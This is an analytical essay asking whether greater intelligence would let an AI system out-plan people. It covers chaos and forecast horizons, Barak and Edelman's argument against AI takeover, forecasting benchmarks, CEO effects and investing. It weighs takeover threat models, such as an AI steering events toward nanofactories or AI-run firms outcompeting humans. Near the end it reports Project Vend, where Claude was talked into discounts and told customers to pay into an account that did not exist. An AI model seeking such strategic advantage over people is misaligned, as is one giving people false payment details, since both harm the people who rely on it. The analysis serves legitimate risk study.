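A government that arms a neighbour or raises a tariff has to guess what millions of people will do over several years, while a Diplomacy player only has to guess what six rivals will do on a fixed board by the end of the turn. If nobody can forecast world events much better than today's experts do, a more intelligent planner would have few reliable predictions to base its plans on, even if it played games very well.

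### The horizon argument

In November 2022, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman built an argument on this doubt in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical and creative fields. They divide goals by how long it takes to find out whether the work was any good. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge, but nobody can judge a company's ten-year strategy until the company has tried it. They think greater intelligence helps a great deal with the first kind of work and much less with the second, so an AI engineer would be more useful than an AI chief executive.

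The paper's argument relies on the forecast horizon, which is how far ahead anyone can predict a system better than a simple base rate (how often something usually happens). The paper illustrates this with a sketch that contains no data. As events get further away, even the best possible forecast becomes less accurate, and making it takes more skill and information. Eventually its error reaches that of a simple rule, such as expecting next year's growth to match the historical average. Beyond that point, even the most skilled forecaster can do no better than the rule, which anyone can apply, so the ability needed for the best possible forecast falls.

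Barak and Edelman connect this with advice from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied expert prediction since the 1980s. Tetlock tells forecasters to work on questions of middling difficulty, where effort improves predictions most. He tells them to skip "clocklike" questions, which rules of thumb answer well enough, and "cloud-like" ones, where even elaborate models do no better than chance. Barak and Edelman put the strategies of companies and countries beyond this middle range.

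This matters for their view of AI risk because they expect people to have AI tools too. An AI system with long-term goals would have to beat people who use AI with short-term goals for engineering, security and analysis. If its only special advantage is long-range planning, and extra intelligence helps little with such planning, those people can compete with it.

The sketch has no scale, however. The horizon for forecasting a war or an election could be three weeks or thirty years, and experts' current forecasts could be close to the best possible or far worse.

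### Why precision buys so little time

Chaos theory supplies the mathematics behind the argument. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting measurements grows exponentially:

e(t) = e₀ × e^(λt)

Here e₀ is the error at the start, t is time and λ is the rate of growth. If E is the error at which the forecast becomes no better than a simple rule, the horizon is

T = (1/λ) × ln(E/e₀)

The forecast horizon depends on the logarithm of the starting error, so large improvements in measurement extend it only a little. If errors double every two days, their growth rate λ is about 0.35 per day, and each tenfold improvement in precision extends the horizon by ln(10)/λ, or about 6.6 days.

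*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), written for AI Impacts, describes a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks, each two centimetres in radius and five centimetres from the next. Because the disks are curved, two balls on slightly different paths leave a disk at different angles, and they are at least five times as far apart by the time they reach the next one. An uncertainty the width of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres in 12 bounces, so one ball might hit a disk that the other misses. By the same arithmetic, someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path for only about three bounces. Making the placement a million times more precise adds fewer than nine bounces.

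In the formula, better measurements could still extend the forecast horizon without limit. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this may not be true of the atmosphere, because errors in small features, such as a single cloud, grow faster than errors in large ones, such as a storm system. Each further improvement in detail therefore extends the horizon by less. If the first improvement added four days, the second two, the third one, and so on, all of them together would never add more than eight days.

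Chaos rules out some of the more extravagant stories about superintelligence. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends in deadly nanofactories. The AI could not predict that outcome, because some step in the chain would amplify errors too small for any mind to measure.

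### Where extra intelligence pays most

A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay agreed that events are harder to predict further ahead but disputed the shape of their sketch. The commenter argued that the skill needed for the best possible forecast may keep rising with distance, because good rules of thumb for a chaotic system are themselves hard to find, but that a little more intelligence improves the forecast most at middle distances.

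Suppose two forecasters face errors that double every two days. One starts with an error 1% as large as the simple rule's. The other measures ten times more accurately and so starts at 0.1%. Each switches to the rule once the rule is more accurate.

| Days ahead | Ordinary forecaster's error | Better forecaster's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.4% | 4 points |
| 8 | 16% | 1.6% | 14 points |
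| 12 | 64% | 6.4% | 58 points |
| 14 | 100% | 13% | 87 points |
| 16 | 100% | 26% | 74 points |
| 18 | 100% | 51% | 49 points |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Both forecasters do well four days ahead, and neither is useful at 20 days. The better forecaster's advantage is largest at around two weeks, when the ordinary one's forecasts have just stopped being useful. Someone who knew only the ordinary forecaster's record might conclude that nobody could predict anything about day 14.

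This correction weakens Barak and Edelman's conclusion but doesn't overturn it. AI Impacts also makes the point about marginal benefit. It adds that Barak and Edelman's argument shows the difference in skill may be smaller than people expect, but not that it is close to zero. AI Impacts doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligent system, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

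### The test case of weather

Weather is the best-measured chaotic system that people care about, and forecasters check their predictions every day. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, report that computer simulations have improved at a roughly linear rate at predicting the next few days. Beyond about ten days, the simulations do worse than a forecast of the place's usual weather. They guess that short-range improvement has been linear because computer power has grown exponentially while the problem gets exponentially harder.

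AI has recently made hurricane forecasts more accurate. Google DeepMind's model, which *Nature* published in August 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to the news agency AFP in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). Michael Lowry, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), compared the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts through early September. It predicted the paths of storms better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well.

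One extra day extends the forecast horizon only slightly, but it can save many more lives by giving a city more time to evacuate. If errors doubled every two days, the extra day would correspond to errors 29% smaller at every lead time. The official forecasters were among the most practised in the world, with decades of daily feedback, and their predictions of a storm's path could still be improved by that much.

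The two-week limit on useful weather forecasts may be less firm than it looked. In 2025 Vonich and Hakim searched for the starting conditions that would have made an AI weather model's forecasts match the weather that followed. With those conditions, the forecasts stayed useful well beyond two weeks. Some of the corrections probably also made up for faults in the model, since a second weather model gained much less from them. The work suggests that better measurements could extend forecasts further than meteorologists had thought, but the method requires data on the later weather, so it can't provide those measurements in advance.

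It is uncertain how far this carries over to politics. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that chaos is hard to prove in messy systems. AI Impacts reports that networks of neurons can behave chaotically, with errors growing substantially in under a second, so even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original. The person could still be predictable in some ways, just as we can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January without knowing whether it will rain there on a given date two years from now. Many plans require only knowledge of such general patterns, which chaos often leaves intact. That knowledge fails when the patterns themselves shift unpredictably, as political and economic patterns sometimes do.

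*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that if the prevalence of chaos stopped a superintelligent system from planning, it would stop people too, yet people plan successfully all the time by finding the regular parts of the world. The dispute is then over whether people have already found nearly all the useful regularities. That seems unlikely in general, since scientists keep finding more, but it could be true of a narrow subject such as elections.

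### Things that grow without settling down

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Barak and Edelman that they had misapplied chaos theory. A typical chaotic system, such as the weather, varies within fixed bounds. After long enough, the starting conditions no longer matter, and the best forecast is the long-run average. Wealth and technology have no such bound on any scale that matters today. The economy has grown for a very long time without settling at an average level, so an AI system could plan to accumulate resources and technology much further ahead than it could predict particular events.

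Barak answered that such a system can be split into a predictable, growing part and a chaotic part. A fairly simple rule predicts the growing part best, and over a long period the chaotic part is only noise. Complicated rules tend to be more sensitive to noise than simple ones, so in the long run the simple rule accounts for most of the accuracy, and extra intelligence adds little.

Kosoy was not persuaded. She pointed out that processes run on many timescales at once, and that the state a fast process settles into acts as a control on slower ones. A planner can therefore start with the slow process they want to influence and work back to what must happen in the faster ones.

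Barak is probably right about forecasting the trend, since anyone can extend a line on a chart of world output. But a strategist wants to change their own position relative to that line, which can take a lot of skill without requiring a detailed forecast. Suppose two investors start with the same amount, and one finds projects that grow by 10% a year while the other finds projects that grow by 7%. After 30 years, the first will have more than twice as much money. Neither has to know what the world will look like in year 30. The first only has to keep choosing slightly better projects, each of which may pay off within a year or two.

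Barak and Edelman could reply that choosing good projects is short-term work, which they expect AI tools to do for people. That is a fair answer if people have tools as good as the rival's. But their case for safety then depends much more on who has the better short-term AI than on chaos.

### Steering with feedback

Someone sailing across an ocean can adjust the sails along the way, so they don't need to forecast every gust. Suppose again that errors double every two days. A planner who sets a course and leaves it alone for 20 days needs a 20-day forecast, and ends up about a thousand times as far off as at the start. A planner who measures and corrects every day needs only a new one-day forecast each day, and the error grows by a factor of only 1.4 before each correction removes it.

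The 12-bounce limit on predicting the ball's path is correct, but it hardly affects how well anyone can play pinball. Heninger notes that professionals avoid the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball with the flippers, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, and repeat. In the discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, a reviewer quotes the writer Gwern, who says professionals can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because of fatigue.

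Another commenter there argues that faster control, better prediction and stronger intervention can substitute for one another. For example, the superheated gas in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would disperse within milliseconds if left alone. Control systems that are not especially sophisticated hold it in place by reacting very quickly.

The economists Millner and Heyen (2021) study the same trade-off in *Prediction*, which models a decision-maker who has to adapt to a changing world. The decision-maker can adjust in every period, but sudden large changes cost more than gradual ones, which gives a reason to look far ahead. They find that accurate short-run forecasts are often worth more than accurate long-run ones, even when adjustment is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain. The American Economic Association's summary of the work contrasts this situation with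 that of a farmer who chooses a crop at the start of the season and cannot change it if the weather turns bad.

In a strategic contest, a government can revise a budget or a sanctions policy every few months, but it can't take back an invasion. Barak and Edelman's limit matters most for decisions like the invasion, where a planner has to commit before learning how things turn out. In the rest of a long campaign, a system could build up a lead by forecasting a few weeks ahead better than its rivals and acting on those forecasts sooner, even if it couldn't forecast years ahead.

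The examples of control also have a weakness, because neither the pinball nor the gas in a reactor involves an opponent. In a war or an election, the other side is also trying to control the outcome, and it may have more powerful means of doing so. Feedback lets a planner manage without long forecasts, but it gives an advantage only to the side that uses it better.

### What a forecasting score can and cannot show

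Most of the evidence on how well people forecast world events comes from Tetlock's research. In forecasting tournaments in the 2010s, his Good Judgment Project asked thousands of volunteers to estimate the probabilities of world events, and found a small group who were consistently more accurate than everyone else. He called them superforecasters. The company Good Judgment now sells their forecasts.

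Researchers usually score such forecasts with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the score is (p − 1)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and perfect foresight scores zero. If q is the true chance of the event given everything anyone could know, the expected score splits into two parts:

expected score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

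The first part is noise, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the forecaster's own error, which is the only part a better forecaster could reduce.

*AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, reports that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting systems, in figures from October 2025. A perfect forecaster would also score 0.081 if the likelier answer to every question had a true chance of 91%. The score therefore fits equally well with superforecasters having no room above them or, if most of the events were more predictable than that, a lot of room. Nobody can observe the true chances, so the only way to show that there is room is to beat the superforecasters.

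Small differences in the score can also reflect large errors. A forecaster whose probabilities are typically ten percentage points away from the true ones scores only 0.01 worse than one who is exactly right. A government may act very differently if it puts the chance of an attack at 30% rather than 20%.

For a longer test, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, asked 169 superforecasters and subject specialists in 2022 about risks such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. This doesn't show that both were near the limit of accuracy, because two groups with different strengths can easily end up at the same level. Chess champions were also about equal to one another when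 play a thousand rating points stronger was still possible.

### AI systems catch up

ForecastBench sets 1,000 questions at a time about events that have not yet happened, so no system can have read the answers during training. *ForecastBench* (2024) found that expert forecasters were clearly more accurate than the best language model. In the October 2025 figures, the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better. A straight-line projection had the best model matching the superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

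AI systems likely caught up with superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that the performance of several systems was no longer statistically distinguishable from that of superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters the results, collects forecasts from several models and has another language model weigh their reasoning before it gives a final forecast.

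Half of the questions come from time series such as share prices and economic statistics, where it helps to look up a lot of numbers. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often concern one-off events. Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on this second half.

Cassi's system could still be less accurate than the superforecasters, even though their results are statistically indistinguishable. If the two were equally accurate, the system would trail by at least this much overall about 41% of the time by chance. The institute considers the results more consistent with a tie than with an AI lead. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to adjust statistically for the different questions since then. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with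 a human record from two years earlier. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same problem among its own caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Results on the market questions are also harder to interpret, because forecasters receive the current market price with each one. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of results up to August 2026, found that 442 forecasters had done worse than if they had copied the price. The benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and none had beaten the price by more than luck could explain among that many. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Two forecasters who stay near the price will score similarly even if one has better judgement. The result also fits the sceptics' view that a well-informed crowd leaves little for anyone to add, at least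 on questions popular enough to have a market.

Metaculus runs a fairer comparison, because its professionals and AI bots answer the same new questions in the same season. It combines the forecasts of a group of professionals and, separately, those of a team of the best bots. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Could luck explain the gap? |
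|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Unlikely |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | Possibly |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Very unlikely |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Very unlikely |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | Easily |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | Easily |

The newest figures are in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. Four of the ten professionals finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The reported significance level implies a standard error of about three points for the summer result, so the true difference could be around six points larger or smaller than reported. For scale, *AI Forecasting in 2026* puts the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, released about a year and a half apart, at roughly 16 points on a similar measure.

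In August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A year earlier, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

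These results bear directly on a prediction Narayanan and Kapoor made in an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections. When the essay was published, the professionals were ahead by nearly 20 points.

By December 2026 no one had shown a clear AI lead over a team of professionals, so the prediction had not failed. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions. There is good evidence that they equal it, but the evidence that they beat it so far consists of individual rankings and small margins.

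The prediction was based on the view that people are already close to the limit set by chance. If so, the bots' progress should slow sharply as they reach human level. The latest scores are too noisy to show whether this is happening. *AI Forecasting in 2026* estimates that leading models gain about 0.9 points a month, or about three points from one season to the next. That is roughly the standard error of a single season's result, so the small change between spring and summer fits both a plateau and steady progress. At that rate, the bots will need two or three more seasons to build a lead that is unlikely to be due to luck.

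If professional forecasters consult AI systems, a tie between human teams and machines no longer measures what unaided people can do, and a machine lead over unaided people would be harder to see. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, by now a very old model, made people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate.

The AI Futures Project replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 with a short history of forecasting. Someone looking for the limit of forecasting in 1980 would have pointed to professional pundits, in 2010 to individual superforecasters, and in 2020 to superforecasters working in teams without software. Each time, a better method came along. This is a good reason to distrust any claim that the current record is the limit, and the rapid catch-up since 2025 is another. But a history of broken records can't show how much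 room remains.

### From forecasts to strategy

Existing tests provide little evidence about the multi-year plans that Barak and Edelman had in mind. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that the questions resolved so far skew towards the shortest horizons. Nobody has yet been able to check a 2026 system's five-year forecasts. Tests on past events are often compromised because the system already has access to the answers. *AI Forecasting in 2026* treats several earlier claims of superhuman accuracy as unreliable for this reason.

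Strategists also need forecasts of what will happen if they take one action rather than another. Alexander lists such conditional questions, like how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, among those on which AI forecasters have yet to prove themselves. These questions are hard to score because only one of the possible conditions comes true. Even an accurate answer may not show cause and effect. For example, sanctions might often precede wars because governments impose them when war is already likely, and a leader who took such a forecast as advice would wrongly conclude that sanctions start wars.

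An AI system that was only as accurate as human forecasters could still have an advantage in cost and speed. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. In the Metaculus bot tournament of autumn 2025, the top 15 prize winners spent about $1.40 a question. At that price, a government or company could ask a thousand questions every morning for $1,400 and revise its plans by midday. People using only human forecasters would find this hard to match, although they could buy the same service.

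## Running companies and trading in markets

Companies can now buy cheap daily forecasts, but someone still has to decide how to use them. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one run by a human chief executive with the help of AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI systems. They think strategy mostly concerns events too far ahead to forecast, so they expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage.

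In the human-led firm, an AI adviser simulates a decision's effects and explains them in terms people can check. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and managers can then see whether market share rises. An AI chief executive would instead pursue the best long-term strategy it could find, which might have no short explanation. Barak and Edelman compare this to sacrificing the queen in chess because of how the game would continue after every possible reply. The board would have to follow such a strategy on trust, perhaps for years, and Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would do so.

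The comparison leaves out a more ordinary way to run a company better. An AI chief executive could hire slightly better people, set slightly better prices and cancel failing projects a few months sooner, all for reasons a board could understand. Barak and Edelman do consider a system with superhuman "gut feeling", but they saw no evidence for one in what AI had achieved by 2022, when they were writing.

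### What Swedish test scores can show

Barak and Edelman's evidence about human leaders comes from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Men who went on to run firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average (an IQ of about 113). Doctors had scored higher, at about 1.2 (an IQ of about 118), although the chief executives earned three times as much. Members of parliament had scored about 0.7 and mayors about 0.6. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to leading companies and countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

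Critics replied that boards also look for other qualities. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer studied these qualities in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, using the same kind of Swedish records. The data covered 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. At 18, each man had taken a cognitive test and talked to a psychologist, who rated qualities such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. The army also measured his height.

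The median head of a large company (one with assets above about $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83% of men on the cognitive test and 92% in the interview, and was taller than 74%. Adams and colleagues combined the three traits, weighting each by how well it predicted becoming a chief executive. The interview rating received 58% of the weight, the cognitive score 31% and height 12%. On this combined measure, the median head of a large company was in the top 5%.

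People chosen for several traits at once are unlikely to have extreme scores on any one of them. If three traits were unrelated, only one person in a thousand would be in the top tenth on all three. A board that insisted on all three would have very few candidates, most of whom would not be exceptional on any single trait. An AI system may avoid this scarcity, because its developers might be able to improve several abilities together.

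The study also gives Barak and Edelman some support. For every head of a large company, there were more than 100 corporate managers with a better combination of traits than the median large-company head. If these traits decided how well a company did, boards would have plenty of better candidates. The traits explained only about 7% of the variation in the size of firm a chief executive ran and 9% of the variation in pay. Adams and colleagues suggest that experience, connections and luck may account for much of the rest.

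There was no sign, however, that extra ability stopped being useful at the top. Among chief executives, pay rose with cognitive scores in close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, even when the researchers divided the highest scorers into groups of about 1% of the population each. Heads of large firms were more than four times as likely as other men to be in the top 4% on the cognitive test. Pay is an imperfect measure of performance, but a sharp ceiling on the value of intelligence should have flattened the line.

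None of the men in the Swedish records had ability far above the human range, so the records can't show what such ability would be worth. The range of human planning skill may be narrow compared with what is possible, and if so, luck and connections could easily outweigh the differences in skill between people. Barak accepted in the discussion of the essay that he couldn't rule out a large benefit from ability far above human level, though he saw no evidence for one.

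Barak and Edelman also argue that if smarter chief executives made companies much more profitable, companies would have hired them, since they already pay chief executives so much. This assumes that boards can recognise who will do well, which is difficult if luck has a large effect on results.

### How much depends on the chief executive?

Management researchers have tried for decades to measure the "CEO effect", the share of the variation in company performance that coincides with who is in charge. They usually measure performance by return on assets, a year's profit as a percentage of what the company owns. They first remove the variation explained by the year, the industry and the firm's own average. Then they check how much of the remainder they can explain by giving each chief executive a separate average.

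Most estimates attribute about 15% of the variation in company performance to chief executives, according to Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance*. One typical study they cite attributed 13% to chief executives, 12% to industries and 19% to firms, and left 48% unexplained. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) found that the chief executives' share in America has increased since the early postwar decades.

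In 2014 the management researcher Markus Fitza showed that this method finds an effect even where there can't be one. He kept the real list of firms and chief executives but replaced every profit figure with a random number. The method still attributed 13.3% of the variation to chief executives, compared with 17.7% in the real data. Fitza concluded that only about four or five percentage points of the effect were clearly distinguishable from chance.

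The false effect appears because most chief executives serve for only a few years. Someone who throws a die four times will rarely average exactly 3.5, and the method treats the difference as skill. Each additional average absorbs a little noise, so the share that chance produces in random data is roughly

(chief executives − firms) / firm-years

where a firm-year is one firm's result in one year. Quigley and Graffin repeated Fitza's test with 3,627 chief executives, 1,399 firms and 20,348 firm-years. The formula gives 10.9%, very close to the 11.0% that they found.

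They objected to subtracting this figure from the real one. Adjusted R-squared, a standard correction, removes what extra averages would explain by chance. They also tried multilevel modelling, which is designed for data in which yearly results are grouped by chief executive, and chief executives by firm.

| Calculation | CEO effect in real data | CEO effect in random data |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza's original | 17.7% | 13.3% |
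| Quigley and Graffin, same method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, adjusted R-squared | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Quigley and Graffin are right that Fitza subtracted too much. His random data contained only noise, whereas industries and firms account for much of the variation in the real data. In Quigley and Graffin's work, 44% of the variation in the real data was unexplained, compared with 82% in their random data. Scaling the 11 points down in proportion gives about six points from chance, which leaves about 12 of the original 18.

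But this calculation treats luck as independent from year to year, and luck often lasts. A company whose main product comes into fashion may have five good years in a row, and the method will count that luck as the effect of whoever was in charge. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of leadership is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method one uses.

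Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, developed a test that allows for luck that persists over time. They keep each firm's results in order but shuffle the order of its chief executives, without changing how long each one stayed. If leaders matter, results should change when the real leaders change, so the real order should fit the results better than most shuffled orders do. A long boom unrelated to leadership improves the fit of the real and shuffled orders equally.

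One study found little evidence that chief executives affect their firms' performance, but clear evidence that sports coaches affect their teams' results. However, in most settings the study's test is reliable only when leaders account for at least 15% of the variation in results, so it could easily miss an effect of 12%.

In *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens*, Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing who runs a company helps predict results that were not used to build the model. Across 1,245 firms over 20 years, this knowledge helped little. That is discouraging for a board choosing among candidates, though a real effect can be hard to predict when each chief executive has only a few years of results.

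The share of variation that chief executives account for also understates how much they matter. If they account for 12% of the variation in company performance, one who is a standard deviation better than average raises performance by √0.12, or about 0.35, standard deviations. In Quigley and Graffin's data, that is about 2.6 percentage points of return on assets, where the average return was 4.6%. If chief executives accounted for only 4% of the variation, the gain would still be 1.5 points.

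Other studies measure how a firm performs when its chief executive is replaced or absent. *CEOs and Firm Performance* (2025) covers every firm in Hungary from 1992 to 2022 and compares real changes of leadership with imaginary ones in firms whose leader stayed. A chief executive better than the previous one raised performance by 3%, and a worse one lowered it by 2%. Morten Bennedsen and colleagues studied nearly 13,000 small and medium-sized Danish firms and found, according to the business school INSEAD, that a firm's profitability fell by 7% in a year when its chief executive spent five to seven days in hospital.

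The Danish result shows that firms do worse when their leader is away, but a firm may need a competent leader without gaining much from a brilliant one. The Hungarian comparison bears more directly on headroom, and the differences it found are small. Both studies describe people owners had already chosen for the job, so the gap between the best of them and the best possible leader could be much larger than those differences.

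### Gains that ordinary firms leave unused

If competition had already forced firms to run almost as well as possible, better managers could improve little. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested whether it had, using a randomized trial with large textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants from an international firm assessed all the plants in the trial, then spent several months helping a randomly chosen group adopt standard practices, such as maintaining machines on a schedule, recording the causes of defects and tracking stock. The other plants received only the assessment.

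Within a year, the plants that received the extra help were considerably more productive, had fewer defects and kept less stock. Factories elsewhere had used the same practices for decades, but some owners had never heard of them and others had assumed that they wouldn't pay. Better-run competitors had not forced these firms to improve, partly because owners were reluctant to trust anyone outside the family with senior jobs, which limited how large a well-run firm could grow. When the researchers returned years later, the plants had dropped many of the practices but were still better managed than the others.

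The trial undermines the argument that firms must already be hiring the best managers because they would profit from doing so. These firms missed gains that were much easier to find than a brilliant chief executive. But the consultants were human, so the trial measures the gap between ordinary and good human practice, not the room above the best people. That gap may matter more for an AI system competing with ordinary firms. It could take business from thousands of them by consistently following well-known practices, without inventing a strategy beyond human managers' understanding. It would have a much smaller advantage over the best-run companies, or over ordinary firms that bought the same software.

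### Luck and skill among investors

Financial markets should be among the hardest places to find gains that others have missed, because anyone who notices that a share is too cheap can profit by buying it, and that buying raises the price. Investors also produce frequent, comparable results, so researchers can measure their skill more precisely than that of chief executives.

With enough investors, luck alone will produce some excellent records. If 1,000 fund managers each had an even chance of beating the market every year, about one of them would beat it ten years in a row. The economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French accounted for this in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010). They took the real returns of American stock funds and subtracted each fund's average advantage or disadvantage, after allowing for the kinds of shares it held. This gave them imaginary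 funds with the usual ups and downs but no skill. They then repeatedly drew months at random to see how good the luckiest of these funds would look.

One study found that few fund managers had enough skill to cover their funds' costs. As a group, the funds earned about the same as the market before costs and trailed it by roughly the amount of those costs afterwards. Before costs, the best and worst funds' returns were further from average than luck alone would explain, so some managers had skill and others did worse than chance.

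Fund managers can be skilled even when their customers get poor results. Jonathan Berk and Richard Green pointed out in 2004 that investors move their money to managers who do well. As a fund grows, its manager has to buy more of each share or choose less promising ones, and returns fall until they are no better than average. A talented manager may therefore earn large fees while customers do no better than they would elsewhere.

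The Medallion fund is the best-known exception to the finding that professionals rarely beat the market. It belongs to Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician James Simons, and uses computers to make huge numbers of short-term trades. According to Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the fund's average return before fees was several times the stock market's over about three decades. Even after unusually high fees, its investors did far better than the market. This record is too long and consistent for luck to be a believable explanation, although luck can give one fund among thousands a few very good years.

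Medallion was beating the market by a large margin in the same years when someone who had studied only mutual funds might have concluded that nobody could. Its methods remained secret, so most professionals could not learn how much better it was possible to do.

But Renaissance has kept its Medallion fund small compared with the markets it trades in, by closing it to outside investors and regularly paying out profits instead of reinvesting them all. The funds Renaissance sells to outsiders hold larger positions for longer and have done much worse.

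Market impact, the tendency of a purchase to raise the price the buyer pays, limits how much a trader can profitably buy. A common rule of thumb is that the price increase grows with the square root of the size of the trade. Suppose a trader expects a share to rise by 0.3%, and buying $1 million of it pushes the price up by 0.1%. The trader earns the remaining 0.2%, or $2,000. If the trader buys $4 million, the price goes up by 0.2% and the trader earns $4,000, the most possible in this example. If the trader buys $9 million, the price goes up by the full 0.3% and the trader earns nothing.

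A better forecast raises this limit. If the trader could find shares that were about to rise by 0.6%, the most profitable purchase would be $16 million and the profit $32,000. Under this rule, doubling the edge multiplies the profit by eight. Medallion's size limit is therefore specific to its methods, and a more skilled trader could profitably invest more. But that trader's purchases would still use up the opportunities, and large purchases would show others that something was worth buying.

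### Many small bets

Medallion can earn so much from small advantages because it makes so many trades. Investors describe the effect with a rule that Richard Grinold proposed in 1989:

performance = skill per bet × √(number of independent bets)

Performance here means the average profit above a benchmark divided by its standard deviation. Skill is the correlation between forecasts and results, so it is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect foresight. In bets that win or lose the same amount, a skill of 0.05 means being right 52.5% of the time.

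The rule follows from the same arithmetic that determines how many poker hands a player needs to show an edge. Expected profit grows in proportion to the number of bets, but the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. With a skill of 0.05, performance is 0.5 over 100 bets and 5 over 10,000. To reach 5 over 100 bets, an investor would need a skill of 0.5, which means being right about 75% of the time.

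The rule fails when the bets are not independent. If every pair of bets has a correlation r, performance over n bets becomes

skill × √n / √(1 + (n − 1)r)

As the number of bets grows, this approaches skill/√r and then stops improving. A correlation of just 0.01 makes a very large difference:

| Bets in a year | Performance if independent | Performance if correlation is 0.01 | Chance of a losing year, independent | Chance of a losing year, correlated |
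|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 48% | 48% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 31% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.5 | under one in a million | 31% |

With that slight correlation, 10,000 bets are worth no more than 100 independent ones. Investors often discover such correlations in a crisis, when many funds have to sell the same shares at once. Market impact also weakens the rule, because each additional bet tends to be less profitable than the last.

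Chief executives make some of their most important decisions only a few times. A company may buy a large rival once in a decade, and slightly better judgment barely changes the odds that one purchase succeeds. An AI system would have to be far more accurate than people on each such decision to get much better results. It could also make thousands of choices about prices, stock, advertising and job applicants, where small improvements would add up.

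Copies of one system could also run many companies at once. A thousand copies could build up a track record faster than a human chief executive, who has only one career, and this would help earn the trust that Barak and Edelman expect boards to withhold. But the copies would share the same blind spots. If they all misjudged the same recession, having a thousand companies would not spread the risk.

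### AI agents in charge of a business

In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. Andon Labs helped set up the experiment, and its staff did the physical work. Claude chose the stock, set prices, dealt with suppliers and answered customers, but the shop lost money. Customers talked Claude into discounts. It also sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, passed up an offer to buy soft drinks for far more than the usual price, and told people to pay into an account that did not exist.

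A second phase later that year used newer models with better tools, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic added an AI "chief executive" to supervise the shopkeeper, but this helped little because the supervisor approved most requests for special treatment. Requiring the shopkeeper to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more. As in the Indian factories, much of the improvement came from routine procedures.

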